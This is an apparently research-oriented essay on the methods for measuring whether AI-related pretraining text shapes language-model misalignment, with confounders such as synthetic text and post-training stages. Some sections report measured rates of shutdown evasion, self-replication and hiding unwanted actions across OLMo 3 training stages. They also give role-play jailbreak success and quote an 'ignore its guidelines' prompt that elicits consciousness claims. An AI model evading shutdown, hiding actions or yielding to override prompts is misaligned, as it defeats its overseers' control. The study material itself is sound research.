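Models trained with the same recipe on different corpora are still among the best to compare. Penedo and colleagues released 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens from each of a dozen corpora, including the Pile, C4, RefinedWeb, two versions of Dolma and both FineWeb datasets. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) describes a similar set of models trained on 300 billion tokens. Model size, length of training and post-training can't explain differences within each set, but filtering, data mixture and date of collection still can. Many of the corpora also contain the same web pages.

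The small size of these models may also be a problem. In *Open-sci-ref-0.02*, some benchmarks ranked the training datasets clearly, while others gave too little signal to compare them. A test of misalignment could easily give too little signal as well, so a researcher should check that scores differ more between datasets than between two runs on the same dataset.

### Date of collection

The amount of AI-related text in a corpus depends partly on when the developer collected it. A corpus from 2020, for example, can't contain news about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

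Chatbot transcripts and news about AI are part of the treatment, because they are AI-related text. But later crawls also contain chatbot-written recipes, product reviews and homework answers that don't mention AI. They may also contain more benchmark questions and more practice material in the style of benchmarks. Developers have also changed how they filter crawled text and what they add to it. A comparison of corpora from two eras combines the effects of all these changes.

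The date in a corpus's documentation can also be misleading. A page in a 2024 crawl might date from 1998, and a corpus that ends in 2024 might consist mostly of pages from earlier crawls. Deduplication also changes the balance between old and recent crawls. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all snapshots, the oldest snapshots lost the most text. Researchers should therefore calculate how the tokens are spread over crawl dates and not rely on a single cutoff.

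FineWeb records when Common Crawl collected each page, so a researcher could take equal samples from the 2014, 2019 and 2024 snapshots and measure the AI-related text in each. Since all the snapshots went through the same filters, any trend would reflect changes in the web or in how Common Crawl sampled it. Training one model on each sample with the same recipe would then show how collection date affects behaviour. It still wouldn't isolate the effect of AI-related text, because other text on the web changed as well.

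### Training on the test task

Newer models have also been trained more on the kinds of questions researchers use to test them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies how this affects comparisons. Training on the test task includes adding instructions and example answers to pretraining data, rewriting documents as questions and answers, and choosing a data mixture because it improves benchmark scores. It is different from training on the actual test questions, which would be cheating. According to the paper, developers began to report such practices in late 2023. Its examples include versions of OLMo and MAP-Neo, two of the families with open training data.

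The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy and C is the compute used in pretraining. The constant c is the point at which models start to do better than random guessing, and r is the accuracy of a random guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ measures how much better newer models do with the same compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

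They then fine-tuned every model on the same material before testing it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models improved much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

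Two further experiments support that explanation. In the first, the researchers used only older models and fine-tuned one copy of each. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the gap between newer and older models. When the copies and originals were then given the same further fine-tuning, the gap between them shrank to 0.6 points.

They also looked at ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage in the usual format, which takes the model's answer to be the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability. When the same questions were presented as a list of options and the model had to pick a letter, newer models did much better. Only the format had changed, so familiarity with it must account for much of the newer models' advantage.

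This could seriously distort a comparison of misalignment rates, because many of these tests use the same format. In the earlier example of order bias, a model scored 34% because it chose by position in 60% of questions, although its misalignment rate on the others was only 10%. If a newer model had the same underlying rate but chose by position in 10% of questions, it would score 14%. If it had also trained on more AI-related text, that text would appear to have made it much better behaved.

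Fine-tuning both models on the same practice questions before testing them could help, but it changes what the test measures. König and colleagues point out that a comparison after fine-tuning shows how well the models adapt to the task, rather than how pretraining affected their abilities. The risk is greater when testing for misalignment, because practice questions about AIs and shutdown would teach the models how to behave. A researcher should use neutral practice questions in the same format as the test, and use a second, open-ended test to check whether the practice itself changed behaviour.

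More recent work has found that selecting ordinary documents can have similar effects, so a developer can train on the test task without adding any questions to the corpus. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models trained on web documents chosen for their resemblance to benchmark questions. The researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions and removed overlaps with the test questions, but the models still matched the best existing methods with 35–55% of the compute. Quality filters may unintentionally have a similar effect. Wettig and colleagues noticed that the topics and formats FineWeb-Edu increases are similar to those in the mixture they had optimised for MMLU.

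*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) improves the adjustment by replacing fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning at test time, so it needs no separate training data. Before the adjustment, two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models quite differently, but afterwards their rankings agreed much more closely. Where two benchmarks already agreed, the method did not change the rankings. This suggests that familiarity with a task explains some of the disagreement between tests, and two tests of misalignment could disagree for the same reason.

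### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train on synthetic text because it makes training more efficient. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on its synthetic data beat all but one of the 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens from other datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the synthetic data reached the accuracy of one trained on RedPajama up to 7.7 times as fast. K2-Horizon, one of the fully open models, already relies heavily on synthetic text.

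The model that writes such text is often called the teacher. Suppose a developer asks a teacher to rewrite web pages about cooking, car repair and medicine as clear explanations. The teacher's training affects which details it keeps, how certain it sounds, when it adds a warning, and whether it corrects or repeats a false claim on the original page. A model that trains on the results learns to predict text with these traits and may then produce similar text, even if none of the pages mention AI.

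These habits can become common even if synthetic text is a minority of the corpus. If 40% of the explanations in a corpus are synthetic, and safety warnings appear in 30% of those but only 5% of the human-written ones, then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% of all the explanations include a warning, three times the human rate. A keyword search for AI-related text would not distinguish this corpus from one written entirely by people.

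Synthetic text could therefore create a correlation between AI-related text and behaviour. Suppose a recent model's training data contains 40 percentage points more synthetic text and 0.2 points more AI-related text than an older model's. If each point of synthetic text lowers the misalignment rate by 0.25 points, the recent model's rate will be 10 points lower. A researcher who ignores synthetic text would estimate that each point of AI-related text lowers misalignment by 50 points, even if AI-related text has no effect. If the teacher model behaves badly, such as by agreeing with whatever the user believes, AI-related text would instead appear to raise misalignment.

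Existing models can also influence new ones through quality classifiers. Llama 3 70B's ratings determined which pages went into FineWeb-Edu, and GPT-4's conversations helped determine which pages DCLM's classifier selects. People may have written most of these pages, but the filters could still favour a style common in chatbot answers. This influence is probably weaker than that of synthetic text, because a filter can only choose among pages that already exist.

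It is unclear how much of a teacher model's behaviour survives when developers mix its text with trillions of other tokens. Researchers can at least record what share of each model's training data is synthetic, which teacher generated it and what instructions the teacher received. Running the same behavioural tests on the teachers would also help. If the models resemble their teachers more closely than their exposure to AI-related text would predict, synthetic text is a serious rival explanation for their behaviour. Two models with the same teacher should then count as related, even if their developers and web sources are different.

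## Differences in post-training

Two models that share a pretraining corpus can still behave very differently because their developers post-trained them differently. Post-training uses very little text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports that the largest OLMo 2 model was trained on 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion of midtraining data and only 1.6 billion of post-training data. But the post-training data, about 0.03% of the total, teaches the model how an assistant should reply, so it can strongly affect the behaviour that researchers test.

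Post-training can hide a behaviour learned in pretraining, amplify it or install a new one. Suppose base model A chooses the misaligned action in 40% of scenarios and base model B in 20%. A's developer trains hard against such choices and cuts the rate to 10%, while B's developer trains less against them and cuts it to 15%. A then looks better than B, although A's pretraining produced the higher rate. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports a ranking that reversed after post-training in its controlled runs.

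### How behaviour changes from stage to stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a copy of each OLMo model after every stage of post-training. Copies of the same model had the same pretraining, so pretraining data can't explain differences in their behaviour.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 such copies of the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B. They used 76 tasks on behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted actions, and had GPT-4o score the replies. After supervised fine-tuning, 25.0% of replies showed the unwanted behaviour. The share rose to 38.2% after preference optimisation and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the final model. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and code, so it gave little direct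 reward for accepting or resisting shutdown.

If the developers had stopped at step 200, OLMo 3 would have scored 34 points worse with exactly the same pretraining text. The 95% confidence intervals for step 200 (34–58%) and the final model (5–20%) don't overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The height of the peak is less certain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the replies at step 200. The researchers also cut replies off at 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model may not have reached its answer by then, so part of the trend might reflect changes in the length of its reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version also improved, from 35.5% after fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, but the researchers did not test the stages in between.

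Post-training can also increase unwanted behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 gave harmful responses to 39.3% of role-play attacks after supervised fine-tuning and 70.0% after preference optimisation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the developers' own tests, OLMo 2 32B's safety score fell from 93.8 after fine-tuning to 85.9 in the final model, while its TruthfulQA score rose from 61.3 to 73.2. A researcher therefore can't enter "amount of post-training" into a regression as a single number and expect it to have one effect.

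Some tendencies barely change after fine-tuning. According to *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), OLMo 3 got better at spotting incoherent descriptions of research methods during later post-training, but its ability to spot fabricated statistics stayed close to zero. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic change in OLMo 3's attitude to risk after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Both comparisons start with the fine-tuned model, so they can't show whether these tendencies came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

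The first step, fine-tuning, often makes the largest difference. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 of 400 for the base model to 58 after fine-tuning, then only to 49 and 48 in the next two stages. The paper warns that comparing released stages doesn't isolate the effect of one training objective, because the data and settings change too.

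The released versions can also depend on each other in ways their names don't suggest. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that fine-tuning for OLMo 3 Instruct, the ordinary chat version, started from the fine-tuned reasoning model, not the base model. Any similarity between the two may therefore come from this shared fine-tuning. OLMo 3's RL-Zero models are more useful for studying reinforcement learning, because their reinforcement learning started directly from the base model.

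### Where OLMo 2 learned to deny being conscious

Kristina Šekrst's study *Who Put the I in AI?* shows that comparing two corpora can easily suggest the wrong cause. Chatbots often begin a denial of consciousness with "As an AI language model", and Šekrst investigated where they learn this. Because Dolma, unlike the older Pile, contains many chatbot transcripts, Šekrst predicted that OLMo 2 would learn the denial during pretraining.

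Šekrst tested Pythia 410M at 34 checkpoints and OLMo 2 1B at 32, using 40 test items fixed in advance. One item measured whether "feelings", "emotions", "opinions", "access", "hands" or "data" was most likely to follow "As an AI language model, I don't have". Other items covered ten statements, such as "I am conscious" and "I have feelings". Šekrst presented each statement in five ways, including as a direct question, as a question to a chatbot in a story, and as a question after telling the model that it had no inner life. At every checkpoint, the model wrote 25 continuations for each version of each statement.

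The prediction failed. At the end of OLMo 2's main pretraining, "feelings" had a probability of 0.0013 among the six words, and "access" had 0.963. The probability of "feelings" had not exceeded about 0.02 since the first billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then raised it nearly 200-fold, to 0.246.

Counts of phrases in the training data help to explain this. These are the occurrences per billion tokens:

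| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Fine-tuning data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

On the web, people write "I don't have access" far more often than "I don't have feelings", and the base model's completions followed that pattern. The standard chatbot phrase was more than 9,000 times as frequent in the fine-tuning data as in Dolma.

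The phrase occurs 742 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and 1,737 times in the 0.65 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, so the absolute counts differ by a factor of only 2.3. If each occurrence had the same effect wherever it appeared, pretraining should have produced a sizeable part of the change, but it produced almost none. The total number of occurrences across all stages would therefore be a poor guide to this behaviour.

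The study can't show why the fine-tuning examples had so much more effect. They were denser, came later in training, and many were replies by an assistant. Pretraining text more often described chatbots in the third person. Phrases such as "the chatbot said" appear in both pretraining corpora but only once in the fine-tuning and preference data combined.

The intermediate stages of OLMo 2 show that its tendency to deny being conscious came mostly from fine-tuning. Comparing only the finished assistant with Pythia would have suggested that newer web text taught the model this denial, because a phrase absent from the older corpus appears in the newer one and the models' behaviour differs in a matching way.

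Pretraining may still have contributed. Pythia 410M described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, all apparently by accident. The OLMo 2 base model did so in 765 of 40,000, and 74% of these came from the prompt about a chatbot in a story. It had evidently learned to write chatbot characters, perhaps from the newer corpus, but it was also more than twice as large as Pythia 410M and trained on 13 times as many tokens. Šekrst did not fine-tune Pythia on the same data, so we don't know whether learning this character first made the denial easier to train into OLMo 2.

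### What the chat template hides

Post-training can also leave much of a model's earlier behaviour intact but out of sight. Šekrst gave the post-trained models the same prompts with and without their chat template. The percentages below cover all ten statements:

| Response | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final model | Final model without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
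| Affirms the statement when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| Denies it when asked directly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% | 36.0% |
| Denies it after being told it has no inner life | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 48.8% |

Without the template, the final model answered much like the base model, although it still called itself an AI about three times as often. The jump in the probability of "feelings" doesn't depend on the template, since Šekrst measured it with plain text at every stage.

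When asked plainly whether it was conscious, the final model said no in 23 of 25 replies, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. The fine-tuned model had said yes to the second prompt only 3 times in 25, so later training made the model less willing to claim consciousness when asked plainly and more willing when told to ignore its guidelines. Testing with only one of these prompts would give a misleading picture of what post-training did.

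The study's models had only 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a set phrase is probably easier to install than a general tendency to deceive. The labels came from word patterns that counted any reply containing "no" as a denial, which helps explain the base model's high denial rate.

The search of Dolma is a more serious problem because Dolma is a rather poor proxy for OLMo 2's training data. Walsh and colleagues report that 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens came from DCLM. Only smaller sources, such as academic papers and Wikipedia, came from Dolma. Researchers could now repeat the count on the actual mixture, since infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page lists a searchable index of it, with 4.58 trillion tokens by infini-gram's count.

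If the phrase is as common in the pretraining mixture as in Dolma, the mixture contains about 1,300 copies. It could contain many more, because DCLM's filter selects for text that resembles conversations with GPT-4. At ten times Dolma's rate, there would be about 13,000 copies, over seven times as many as in the fine-tuning data. The phrase would still be more than 900 times as frequent in the fine-tuning data, and the weak effect of the pretraining copies would be even more surprising.

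### Biases that begin in pretraining

Some behaviour does not come from fine-tuning. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) traced a different kind of behaviour, bias towards particular answers, through OLMo 3 7B. They gave the model 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and counted it as biased on a prompt if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model usually still gave its favourite answer, and shallow if it didn't.

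The base model was biased on 17.8% of the prompts. This rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference optimisation and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the increase was in shallow biases, which rose from 8.0% to 38.9%, while deep biases rose from 9.8% to 12.6%. The fine-tuned model's favourite answer matched the base model's for 62% of its deepest biases, compared with 21% of its shallowest.

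This suggests that researchers studying AI-related text could rewrite each misalignment scenario in many ways and look separately at the choices that stay the same across versions. Those choices would be better candidates for an influence from pretraining, though findings about favourite butterflies may not apply to decisions about shutdown. The comparison with the base model also has the format problem described earlier, because Vo and colleagues gave the base model a plain question-and-answer layout.

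They also looked for single fine-tuning examples that could explain a bias, and sometimes found one. When asked for a random number, the base model always chose 1, while the fine-tuned model chose 42 in 73% of replies. The fine-tuning data contains a dialogue in which the assistant picks 42. But most biases had no such match, probably because their causes were spread over many examples. A search for individual stories about dangerous AI could fail for the same reason, even if such stories had a large combined effect.

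### Why post-training is awkward to adjust for

Developers test a model and choose its post-training in response to what they find. If they chose it without looking at the base model, it would be an ordinary confounder, and researchers could compare models with the same kind of post-training.

OLMo 2 is a well-documented example. Its developers started from *Tulu 3* (2024), a public post-training recipe whose preference data was chosen for its effect on test scores. They found that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the recipe used for Llama 3.1. They sampled answers from development versions of OLMo 2 to build separate preference datasets for the 7B and 13B models. When the 13B model scored lower than expected in mathematics after reinforcement learning, they gave it two more rounds of that training.

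Walsh and colleagues noticed that instructions mentioning a knowledge cutoff date were associated with invented dates and replies that began "As an AI language model", the phrase that Šekrst studied, so they removed these instructions from the fine-tuning data for the 1B and 32B models. Šekrst tested the 1B model but appears to have counted phrases in the original Tülu 3 data, so the phrase may have been less frequent in this model's fine-tuning data.

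When developers respond in this way, post-training can be both a confounder and a mediator. Suppose each percentage point of AI-related text adds 10 points to the misalignment rate, and each unit of safety training removes 5 points. An older model with neither has a rate of 20%. A newer model has 1% AI-related text and three units of safety training. Its developer added two units because that is now standard, and the third because the text made the base model behave badly. The newer model's rate is 20 + 10 − 15 = 15%.

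A direct comparison suggests that the text lowered misalignment by 5 points. If we hold safety training fixed, the text raises it by 10. If we remove only the two standard units and let the developer respond as before, the text raises it by 10 − 5 = 5. The last two figures are both correct. The 10-point figure is the text's effect under a fixed set of post-training data, while the 5-point figure is its effect when the developer follows a fixed policy, such as adding safety training whenever a base model fails a test.

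König and colleagues define a causal effect with the rest of the recipe held fixed, so a researcher has to say whether that means keeping the same data or the same procedure for producing it. This choice is unavoidable when preference data is sampled from the model itself, because the same procedure produces different data when run on a different base model.

Comparing models with equal post-training can also create a bias. If developers decide how much safety training to use by measuring how badly the base model behaves, two models with equal amounts of safety training must have had equally misaligned base models. The one trained on more harmful AI-related text must then have had less of some other harmful influence, such as hostile forum posts. The comparison would show no effect of AI-related text, however large its real effect. Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes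 (here, the AI-related text and the forum posts) influence the variable that the researcher holds fixed.

### Comparing only base models

Researchers can avoid these problems by testing the models before post-training. This takes few resources and lets them include Pythia, which had no post-training. It is a sensible way to study what a model learned from its corpus, but it has several drawbacks.

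Base models may already have trained on instructions. Walsh and colleagues included FLAN, a large collection of tasks with answers, in OLMo 2's midtraining data. It made up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token mixture for the 7B model, or about 8.3 billion tokens. That is more than 12 times Šekrst's estimate of the size of the later fine-tuning data. FLAN is mostly short tasks rather than chatbot conversations, but it could still make OLMo 2 better than Pythia at answering test questions. Using a checkpoint from before midtraining would avoid this difference, but it would also leave out any AI-related text that came later.

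A base model's answers are also hard to interpret. If the model continues a story with a chatbot that refuses to shut down, it may only have learned that fictional chatbots do this. The result doesn't show that an assistant built from the model would act the same way.

Some differences also appear only after fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured belief bias, the tendency to judge a logical argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. On one version of the test, where 0 means no bias, the base models OLMo-7B and T5-11B scored 0.04 and −0.03. After their usual fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. The difference therefore apparently came from pretraining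 rather than the fine-tuning data, even though it was not visible in the base models' scores.

### Giving every model the same post-training

The swap is an example of the other usual remedy, in which researchers take several base models and post-train them all in the same way. Using at least two kinds of post-training is much more informative than using one. Here are some invented misalignment rates:

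| | Post-training 1 | Post-training 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model A** | 12% | 30% |
| **Base model B** | 8% | 14% |

If A's developer had used the first kind of post-training and B's developer the second, the released models would score 12% and 14%, and B would look worse. The full table shows that A is worse by 4 points with the first kind and by 16 with the second. A study that used only one kind would show only one of these gaps, not how much the gap depends on post-training.

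Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. The models' bias scores grouped better by base model (0.104 on a standard measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1) than by fine-tuning data (0.028). Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. Models that other people had built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

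Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a lot. The study did not include preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, so it provides no evidence about their effects. Its results support a claim about pretraining as a whole, not about the text in particular. Identical post-training rules out one rival explanation, but OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size and architecture as well as in corpus, and any of these could have caused the grouping.

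Outsiders can already repeat post-training with public data. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) describes applying fine-tuning and preference optimisation to another base model, using Tülu 3's data and default settings. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated all three stages of OLMo 3 Instruct's post-training with the released data, using eight GPUs for the preference stage. But a larger comparison would take much more compute, because eight base models, two kinds of post-training and three seeds make 48 runs of every stage.

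Cheaper post-training methods may change the result. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models' average bias scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

It is also unclear what "the same" post-training should mean. A learning rate that suits Llama 3.1 is too low for OLMo 2, so identical settings would train some models less effectively than others. Tuning the settings for each model would avoid this but make the treatment less uniform. Preference data sampled from OLMo would suit OLMo better than Pythia, while sampling new answers from every model would give each one different data. In a first study, researchers could avoid the sampling problem by using supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of human-written dialogues. They could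 also try several learning rates for every model and report all the results.

The shared fine-tuning data needs checking too, because it can have its own leanings, including political ones. Standard chatbot data also contains thousands of statements about what an AI is and does, which could overwrite the influence of the pretraining text that the researcher wants to measure. One solution is to fine-tune two copies of each base model, one on data with these statements and one on data without them. Doing this with Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 1B would test whether a model that can already write chatbot characters more readily learns to deny being conscious, though the two models would still differ in much more than their exposure to chatbots.

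## Statistical adjustment and correlations within one model

A researcher who has recorded each model's size, length of training, filtering, data mixture, date and post-training can include them all in a regression to see how much AI-related text helps predict behaviour beyond these factors. A researcher can also study one model at a time and check whether its behaviour varies across topics in line with its training text. Both methods are far cheaper than training new models. Researchers have tried the first with benchmark scores and the second with political opinions.

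### Regression across 92 models

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu and colleagues gathered 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's architecture, number of training tokens and documented shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic text. Few developers had released their corpora, so many of these shares were missing. To help fill this gap, the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, and used GPT-4o mini to sort the texts into the same categories.

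They then trained decision trees to predict the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. They split the models into three groups and predicted each group's scores using trees trained on the other two (three-fold cross-validation). One version used only the number of parameters and training tokens, and another could also use the other features. The extra features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. On TruthfulQA, the error fell from 2.75 to 2.29 percentage points, while guessing the median score gave an error of 3.72 points.

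The study found that web data is associated with lower truthfulness, but its TruthfulQA predictor was the share of a model's own writing that resembled web text, not the documented share of web text in the model's corpus. In a check on models with open data, the two shares correlated at 0.92 for web text but only 0.37 for books. Those models came from only three corpora, so the check is closer to three observations than to the 28 or so that its p-values imply.

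A model's writing also depends on its training. If a developer adds practice questions to a corpus, the resulting model might write less like a web page and also do better on TruthfulQA. The two results would then correlate even though neither caused the other.

### Why better prediction does not show a cause

A feature can be very useful for predicting a model's score and still have no effect on that score, because a predictor only estimates the score of the model as it is. Estimating the causal effect of training text requires estimating what the score would have been if the developer had used different text.

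Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network, is a possible example. The type a model used helped to predict its TruthfulQA score. In a separate analysis that controlled for parameters and training tokens, models with a variant called RMSNorm scored 2.3 points higher on average across six benchmark settings. RMSNorm may improve scores slightly, but it is also common in newer models, which are trained on newer data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that architectures and data mixtures probably changed together over time. AI-related text could predict behaviour for the same reason, because it also indicates roughly when a developer built a model.

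Data features can also identify a model's family. The 92 models include 17 versions of Pythia, and the paper mentions no rule for keeping families together in cross-validation. When one Pythia model is in the test group, an average of about 11 others would therefore be in the training groups. All 17 were trained on nearly the same mixture, so a decision tree could use the share of web text to separate Pythia from other families and then predict a score close to those of the other Pythia models. This would reduce the prediction error without showing whether web text affects the scores.

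The tiny p-values don't show that the improvement would appear in a different set of models. The TruthfulQA p-value, about 10⁻¹⁷, comes from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds on the same models. It shows that the improvement did not depend on one lucky split. Running more seeds would make the p-value even smaller without adding any models.

Liu and colleagues say that causal claims need experiments, and they ran some. They trained models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from Dolma and varied only the data mixture. In the truthfulness runs, they changed the share of web text and kept the other sources in the same proportions to each other:

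| Web text | TruthfulQA accuracy | Preference for false answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.86% | 0.2363 |
| 50% | 28.40% | 0.2342 |
| 90% | 28.03% | 0.2462 |

Accuracy fell as the regression had predicted, but the total drop was only about seven of the test's 817 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the paper lists only one seed. The second measure, which compares the probabilities of the best true and best false answers, was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. These runs therefore give only weak support to the finding about web text. Each run took about six hours on eight GPUs, so repeating them with more seeds would take fairly little compute. Regression may be most useful for deciding which experiments of this kind to run.

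### AI-related text in a regression

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* spreads AI-related text across four broad categories. Its classifier instructions put news and forums under web text, novels under books, research papers under academic text, and chatbot transcripts under reference works.

Suppose 0.3% of web text is AI-related and no other text is. A corpus with 90% web text then contains 0.27% AI-related text, and one with 60% web text contains 0.18%. If each percentage point of AI-related text adds 10 points to the misalignment rate, this difference of 0.09 percentage points changes the rate by 0.9 points, which is much smaller than the predictor's average error on TruthfulQA.

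Counting AI-related text in the models' own writing would not solve this. If 0.3% of a model's output is about AI, a sample of 10,000 texts will contain about 30 AI-related ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 43. The share in the output may also differ from that in the corpus, as it seems to for books.

Even with perfect measurements, a researcher can adjust for date only if models from the same period trained on different amounts of AI-related text. König and colleagues call the general requirement conditional positivity, which means that every level of the treatment must have some chance of occurring at each combination of the control variables.

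Suppose that every corpus collected before 2022 contains less than 0.1% AI-related text, and every later one contains more than 0.3%. Then neither period has models trained on both small and large amounts of such text to compare. A regression will still produce a coefficient, but it will depend on an assumption about the shape of date's effect, such as a straight line, which cannot be tested with these models. Each added control makes the problem worse, and a sample of ten models has few degrees of freedom to begin with.

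### Correlations across topics

Ceron and colleagues asked whether the opinions of OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B on eight policy issues matched those in each model's own training data, rather than comparing the models directly.

To measure the models' opinions, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare. They put each statement to each model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version. Some versions negated or reversed the statement, so a model that agreed with everything would not appear to have strong opinions. To measure the opinions in the training data, they drew random samples of documents and used language models to pick out the political ones. GPT-5.4 mini then classified each of these as supporting or opposing each policy. The stance of a corpus on an issue is

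stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. It runs from −1 to 1, like the score for the models.

Correlations across the eight issues were mostly very high:

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
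| OLMo 3 after preference optimisation | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation was 0.88 across seven pairs of model and dataset, but five of them involve stages of OLMo 3. The correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

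Looking at one model at a time removes several rival explanations. OLMo 3 has the same 7 billion parameters, architecture and length of training whether it answers about migration or welfare, so these can't explain why the two answers differ. They might make all its opinions stronger or weaker, but they are unlikely to produce a pattern across issues that matches the corpus.

Differences between the topics themselves remain. Suppose a model learns from novels and advice columns that people in difficulty deserve help. Its answers might then favour free childcare even if it had never trained on a document about welfare policy. People who write about welfare may hold the same values, so its answers would match the views in its political documents. Removing all of those documents might hardly change its answers.

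Post-training also affects some topics more than others. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 6 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 in Dolma 3. Stances in the fine-tuning data are also significantly stronger than in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. Testing the base model avoids this problem, and OLMo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92. This suggests the pattern existed before post-training, but not that the political documents produced it.

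### When every corpus gives the same answer

As with the Supreme Court cases, a model would also match a corpus it did not train on. The stances of the Pile and RefinedWeb, calculated from the published document counts, are almost the same:

| Policy | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | 0.37 | 0.36 |
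| Open foreign policy | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.47 | −0.41 |

These two columns correlate at 0.997, above the average of 0.96 for the pretraining datasets. We can use such figures to work out how well a model must match another model's corpus. If a model correlates with its own corpus at r, and the two corpora correlate at c, its correlation with the other corpus must lie between

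rc − √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)) and rc + √((1 − r²)(1 − c²))

For Falcon2, r is 0.88 and c is 0.997, so the model's correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91. OLMo 3's base model must correlate with the Pile at 0.76 or more, and might correlate with it more strongly than with Dolma 3. A high correlation between a model and its own corpus is therefore poor evidence that this particular corpus shaped the model's opinions.

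The results also don't explain why models differ. Pythia and Falcon2 were trained on corpora with nearly identical measured stances, but Pythia leaned slightly towards restricting migration and Falcon2 leaned against restricting it. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as associative rather than causal.

### Why AI is only one topic

The same method doesn't work for AI as a whole, because AI is a single topic. A model and its training corpus provide only one pair of values, the average portrayal of AI in the corpus and the model's misalignment rate, and a correlation can't be calculated from one pair.

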